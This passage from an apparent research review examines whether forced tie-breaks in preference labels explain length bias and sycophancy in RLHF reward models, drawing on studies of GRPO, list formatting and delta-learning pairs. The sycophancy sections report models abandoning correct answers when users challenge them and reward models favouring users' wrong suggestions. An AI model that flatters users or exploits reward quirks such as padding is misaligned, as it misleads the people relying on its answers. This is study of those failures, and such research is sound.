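Whether the argument carries over to GRPO depends on the source of the reward variance. The main experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger improvements under GRPO. This can't be true when the extra variance comes only from the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten leaves every advantage unchanged. It is more plausible when the variance comes from a mixture of good and bad responses.

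One result in *SoliReward* seems to support the objection. In one run, the researchers kept the ties and added a second loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail. The average margin between passing and failing videos narrowed from 3.72 to 2.97, while accuracy hardly changed. After policy training, human fidelity was 0.8826 instead of 0.8999, and motion quality was 0.1154 instead of 0.3302, lower even than without ties.

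The researchers blame the narrower margin, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a uniform narrowing here too. They more convincingly observe that the added loss pushes scores toward two values, one for passing videos and one for failing videos. That can erase real differences among the passing videos, and the division then amplifies whatever noise remains. Ties between passing videos could have the same effect if annotators passed videos of clearly different quality.

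Flattening the reward need not slow learning if it removes only reward differences unrelated to quality. When optimisation is weak, the approximation behind Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to quality as well as length, so average quality rises by about Cov(quality, reward)/β. Suppose the reward is quality plus a bonus for length, and length is unrelated to quality among the policy's responses. Removing the bonus lowers the reward variance but leaves this covariance unchanged, so quality improves just as much. Coin-flip labels on slightly unequal pairs do slow learning at the same β, because they also shrink the reward gaps that reflect real differences in quality.

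## How far forced ties explain length bias and sycophancy

Chatbots often write longer answers after training on human preferences, and they become more willing to agree with a user who is wrong. Forced ties are one explanation for both changes. When judges must choose between two answers they find equally good, they pick the longer or more agreeable one. The reward model then learns to give slightly higher rewards for length or agreement, and policy training turns that small difference into a strong tendency.

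The egg example shows that this could happen, since a 60% lean on ties produced a policy that nearly always writes the longer answer. Showing that it does happen requires evidence for each step. Judges must lean the same way on pairs that other careful judges have found equal. Changing only the labels on those pairs must change what the reward model prefers. And a policy trained on the biased labels must end up wordier or more agreeable than one trained on fair labels.

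Other explanations predict some of the same results:

- People may really value longer or more agreeable answers. They would then choose them even when they can declare a tie.
- The clear pairs may teach the habit, either because the better answer is often the longer one or through correlation leakage. The habit would then survive if the developer dropped every tie.
- The starting model may already have the habit. Models trained on the same labels would then differ according to where they started.

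All of these can be true at once, so the question is how much of each habit the ties account for.

### Length bias without a forced choice

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth in answer length during RLHF to the reward model. Early researchers had noticed this growth but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. The study used three datasets, each labeled differently. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical question site won. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply under normal instructions and another under instructions to be unhelpful, and the first automatically won.

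| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after policy training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, such answers scored hardly any higher after training, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

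Of the three datasets, only WebGPT could contain forced ties, because voters on a question site never have to choose between two answers and nobody judged the RLCD pairs. All three reward models still learned to favour longer responses, so length bias doesn't require forced choices.

WebGPT's labels favored longer responses the least, but its rewards correlated with length the most. A likely reason is that its reward model learned little besides length. It predicted the winner of new pairs only 61.5% of the time, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. When a reward model can't measure quality, even a slight preference for length can decide most of its rankings.

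People also favour longer answers when they can declare a tie. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 50,000 votes from Arena, which has a tie button, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Some voters may ignore the button and break ties by length, but at least part of the difference probably reflects a real preference for length or arises because better answers tend to be longer.

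### Which pairs teach the length bias

Singhal and colleagues also looked for the training pairs responsible by recording the reward gap between the winning and losing responses in every pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. The longer response had usually won in pairs where the reward model was confident and right, while the shorter one had won in the overwhelming majority of pairs where it was confident and wrong. The researchers suggest that reward models rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the winner. That would count against the forced-tie explanation, because an easy pair has a clear winner.

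However, the same pattern would appear if the bias came from ties. If a reward model learned a length weight of 0.405 solely from tie-breaks that tended to favor longer answers, it would give a tie a gap of 0.405 when the longer answer won and −0.405 when the shorter one did. When the ties were sorted by gap, the longer answer would have won every pair at the top and lost every pair at the bottom. Sorting can therefore show that a model uses length, but not which labels caused it to.

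In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained new reward models on roughly the half of the data where the original model had low confidence. If the easy pairs caused the bias, removing them should have mostly eliminated it. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Forced choices that favour the longer of two near-equivalent responses would produce the WebGPT result. This is weak support, though, because a low-confidence pair may have a clear winner that the model failed to identify.

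They also balanced the data by removing pairs until, at each length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. This brought the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, so the correlation on those datasets probably came mainly from an overall lean toward longer responses in the labels, whether in ties or in clear pairs. The balanced WebGPT model was right only 52.6% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing useful either. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time.

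Balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the correlation remained 0.62, so the bias there must come from something other than how often the longer reply wins. It could come from correlation leakage or from some other feature that correlates with length.

Developers can also add pairs that counteract the bias. Moya and colleagues describe a method by Kim and colleagues (2025) that adds counterfactual pairs to reduce length bias. They note that many of these pairs remain even after filtering, which makes training more expensive. Reducing the bias this way doesn't show what caused it. For example, adding balanced ties lowers the weight on length even if the reward model learned that weight from clear pairs.

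### When people and reward models disagree

If reward models copy how people break ties, people should favour the same features as the models when nothing else differs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrote the result back towards the original, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models had all trained on the same public preference dataset, from Skywork.

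Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for the human judgements and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features, which seems to rule out human tie-breaks as the source of the reward model's preference for them.

However, the people in this study could answer "Tie" for at least four of the five features. Someone who can't choose between a plain answer and a padded one might answer "Tie" if allowed, but pick the padded one if forced, so we can learn little about forced choices from the −0.12. These people also hadn't labelled the reward models' training data, where the labels did favour some of the features. When only one of two responses had a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

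A reward model's correlation with a feature can also be larger than the correlation in its training labels, because the model always picks the response with the higher score. Suppose labellers pick the response with more of the feature in 55% of ties. The correlation in their labels is 0.10, and the reward model learns a weight of 0.20. If the gap between the two scores also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the response with more of the feature 66% of the time, a correlation of 0.31. A modest human preference could therefore produce a correlation close to the observed 0.36. It couldn't explain a reward model that favours a feature the labellers disliked. That would need another explanation, such as leakage from clear pairs.

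For sycophancy, the reward models picked the flattering version about as often as people did. AI judges that compared the answers directly picked it 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The figure for people may understate their preference for flattery, because the paper's measure counts a tie as a failure to prefer the flattering version. If 20 of every 100 pairs had ended in ties, the flattering version would have won 50 of the other 80, or 62.5%. Still, AI judges seem more likely than people to be the source of labels that favor flattery.

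AI judges also differ from one another. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted reward models that score a response on named traits and give each trait a weight. The labels came from AI judges following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy was positive with Gemma as the judge, near zero with Qwen, and negative with GPT-OSS. These weights come from whole sets of comparisons, so we can't tell from them whether Gemma's preference for sycophancy was stronger on ties.

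### How few leaning labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether biased labels on ties can bias a reward model. They began with preference data in which every pair had a clear difference in quality scores, and removed all responses containing lists. They then took responses with lists, made copies without the list formatting, and added these pairs to the data with the list version labeled as the winner. Since the pairs differed only in formatting, they were ties that were always broken in favor of the list.

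| Added list pairs, relative to the original data | How often the reward model preferred the list version |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The data had at most 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. The preference for bold text took more added pairs to develop but ended up stronger, rising from 57.5% to 88.0% with the 0.70% addition.

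Real judges are rarely this consistent. If the list version won 60% of ties, it would win 1,500 of 2,500 and lose 1,000, which would initially raise the weight on lists as fast as 500 one-sided labels, or 3.5% of a dataset this size. In HH-RLHF, about a fifth of the pairs had a preference strength near zero. Later in training, the effects would differ, because the weight learned from a 60% win rate levels off at 0.405, while the weight learned from one-sided labels has no such limit.

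The researchers also trained policies with these reward models. DPO increased bold text and lists, especially with the biased reward models. Repeated rounds of DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, amplified the formatting more than a single round did. Biased labels on ties can therefore bias a policy through the reward model, at least for formatting.

The experiment also supports the rival explanations. The policy's starting model already used a lot of lists and bold text, and DPO increased both even with the reward model whose preference data contained neither. That reward model also preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Some of the formatting habit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the models' earlier training.

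Newer reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models maths questions, each with a wrong answer and two versions of the correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a verbose one of about 480. An older model ranked the correct answer first more often when it was verbose. Several recent models ranked it first less often when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

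### Ties that only look equal

Sycophancy involves a different kind of tie. When a user is mistaken, an answer that corrects the mistake is better than one that agrees, but the two may look equally good to a judge who doesn't know the facts. The judge may then choose the friendlier one.

Shapira and colleagues work out when such choices teach a reward model to favour agreement. Their Definition 2 considers mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For a given prompt, with both responses drawn from the starting policy, the bias statistic is

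B = average over mixed pairs of log[P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins)]

Theorem 4 covers the case where labels are plentiful and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The log odds for each pair then equal its reward gap, so B is the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. Agreeing responses therefore get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when B is positive.

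B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 85% of corrections look no better to judges than an agreeing answer, and the agreeing answer wins 60% of those comparisons. The other 15% give such good evidence that they win 95% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52% of all comparisons, but B is 0.85 × 0.405 − 0.15 × 2.94 = −0.10, so the average reward favours correction. With these win rates, the apparent ties would have to outnumber the clear corrections by more than seven to one for agreeing answers to have the higher average reward. Forced ties are therefore most likely to cause sycophancy on questions where judges can seldom tell who is right.

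Theorem 5 allows for labels that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model:

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.405 and the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees that agreement receives more reward as long as the average error is below 3.6 percentage points.

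B is the same whether judges break ties in favour of agreement or think the agreeing answer is better. Shapira and colleagues suggest that B may be positive because the agreeing answer feels more supportive or because the judge shares the user's misconception. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that judges were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as in HH-RLHF.

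To measure how often reward models favour agreement, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt containing a user's mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

A reward model could produce this result without any preference for agreement. If it has learned the wrong answer to a question, it will score that answer highly whoever suggests it. To rule this out, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

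Three of the five reward models came from the same Skywork training pipeline but started from different language models. They favoured the user's wrong answer in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. The highest figure came from a much smaller model, but the two of similar size still differed by seven percentage points, so labels alone don't determine how sycophantic a reward model becomes.

Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation, but this didn't work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, or caused other problems. Agreement is the right response when the user is right, so it isn't spurious the way padding is.

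### A trait that no single pair displays

Sycophancy can also increase when the labels don't favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a language model with published training data and intermediate versions. They asked it factual questions and then challenged its correct answers, for example with "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

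Almost half of the DPO data consists of "delta-learning" pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing response, so no judge chose between the responses. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35% (an appendix gives 38%). The rate fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

The researchers looked for examples that could have taught this behaviour and found none. Only 4% of the DPO data contained multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of winning responses and 6.4% of losing ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it won 10.6% of the time. If the judges' preferences fully explained the behaviour, DPO on these labels should have reduced sycophancy.

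What the pairs share is the identity of the two models. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the model behind the winners writes response y, and p_R(y) the probability for the model behind the losers. Given two responses y and y′, the odds that y is the winner are

[p_C(y) × p_R(y′)] / [p_C(y′) × p_R(y)]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that fits these odds is log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). Anything the winners' model does more often than the losers' model earns a higher reward, whether or not it makes a response better. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The student became more sycophantic than either, which fits learning from the difference between the models better than imitating one of them. Across many pairs of models, the log of the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the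 winners alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

These pairs are far from ties, since a 32-billion-parameter model usually writes much better answers than one with 0.6 billion. But the formula doesn't depend on quality, so it also applies to two equally good models. If a fair coin picks the winner, the odds are always even, so every reward gap is zero and the difference between the models has no effect on training. If judges pick one model's answers 60% of the time, small differences between the models earn about a fifth of the reward they would if that model always won, and no gap exceeds 0.405. A judge who breaks ties by preferring one model's style could in principle pass on that model's other traits without ever seeing them.

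A weak lean would probably need a lot of data to have this effect. Even with completely consistent labels, 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised the rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%, and matching the full DPO model took about 75,000. Judge-labelled data also doesn't always increase sycophancy. The sycophancy rate of another model, Tülu 3, fell from 11% to 7% after DPO on pairs that GPT had judged. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the responses with delta-learning pairs, the rate rose to 27%.

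Two details in the appendix limit what we can conclude from the main figures. First, the model trained on reversed labels scored 39% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58% for the original labels, partly because it ran out of space before giving an answer. So reversing the labels changed much more than the model's willingness to agree. Second, DPO increased sycophancy only when the challenge named no alternative answer. When the challenge named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and 96.7% after it.

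### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to change only the labels on near-ties and then measure length or sycophancy. Liu, Ge and Zhu assigned random winners to ties, but they did so in a simulation and measured errors in reward gaps. Zhang and colleagues added new pairs instead of relabelling existing ones, and studied formatting. Blank and colleagues changed only the labels, but on pairs that differed in quality.

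A suitable experiment would start with a dataset of forced choices. Several independent judges, with plenty of time and the option to call a tie, would identify the pairs that are about equally good. The researchers would then train reward models on the original forced labels, on balanced labels for the ties, and with the ties removed. The clear pairs would stay the same in every version. The researchers would also train a version in which the longer response wins every tie, to check that the experiment can detect an effect.

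Comparing forced with balanced labels shows whether the tie-breaks consistently favour one kind of response, but not whether they caused all of the bias. In the earlier example where both the ties and the clear pairs favour length, balancing the ties lowers the weight on length from 0.41 to 0.06, while removing them leaves it at 0.45. The clear pairs would therefore have produced the bias on their own, so the drop to 0.06 doesn't mean that the ties caused nearly all of it. Repeating the experiment from several starting models would show how much of the result depends on the model rather than the labels.

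The researchers would also have to train policies and measure more than one feature of their answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to the reward while training a small Llama model with GRPO. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. *Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. It reviews 30 published papers on reducing such biases, none of which reported the evidence needed to tell which had happened.

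A test for sycophancy would use pairs that ordinary labellers find equal but in which one answer is factually wrong. It would have to include both users who are right and users who are mistaken, and fact-checkers would have to identify the wrong answers. With balanced labels, these pairs should no longer reward agreement with the user, but they wouldn't reward the correct answer either. Training another reward model on the fact-checkers' verdicts would show how much accuracy the coin-flip labels lose.
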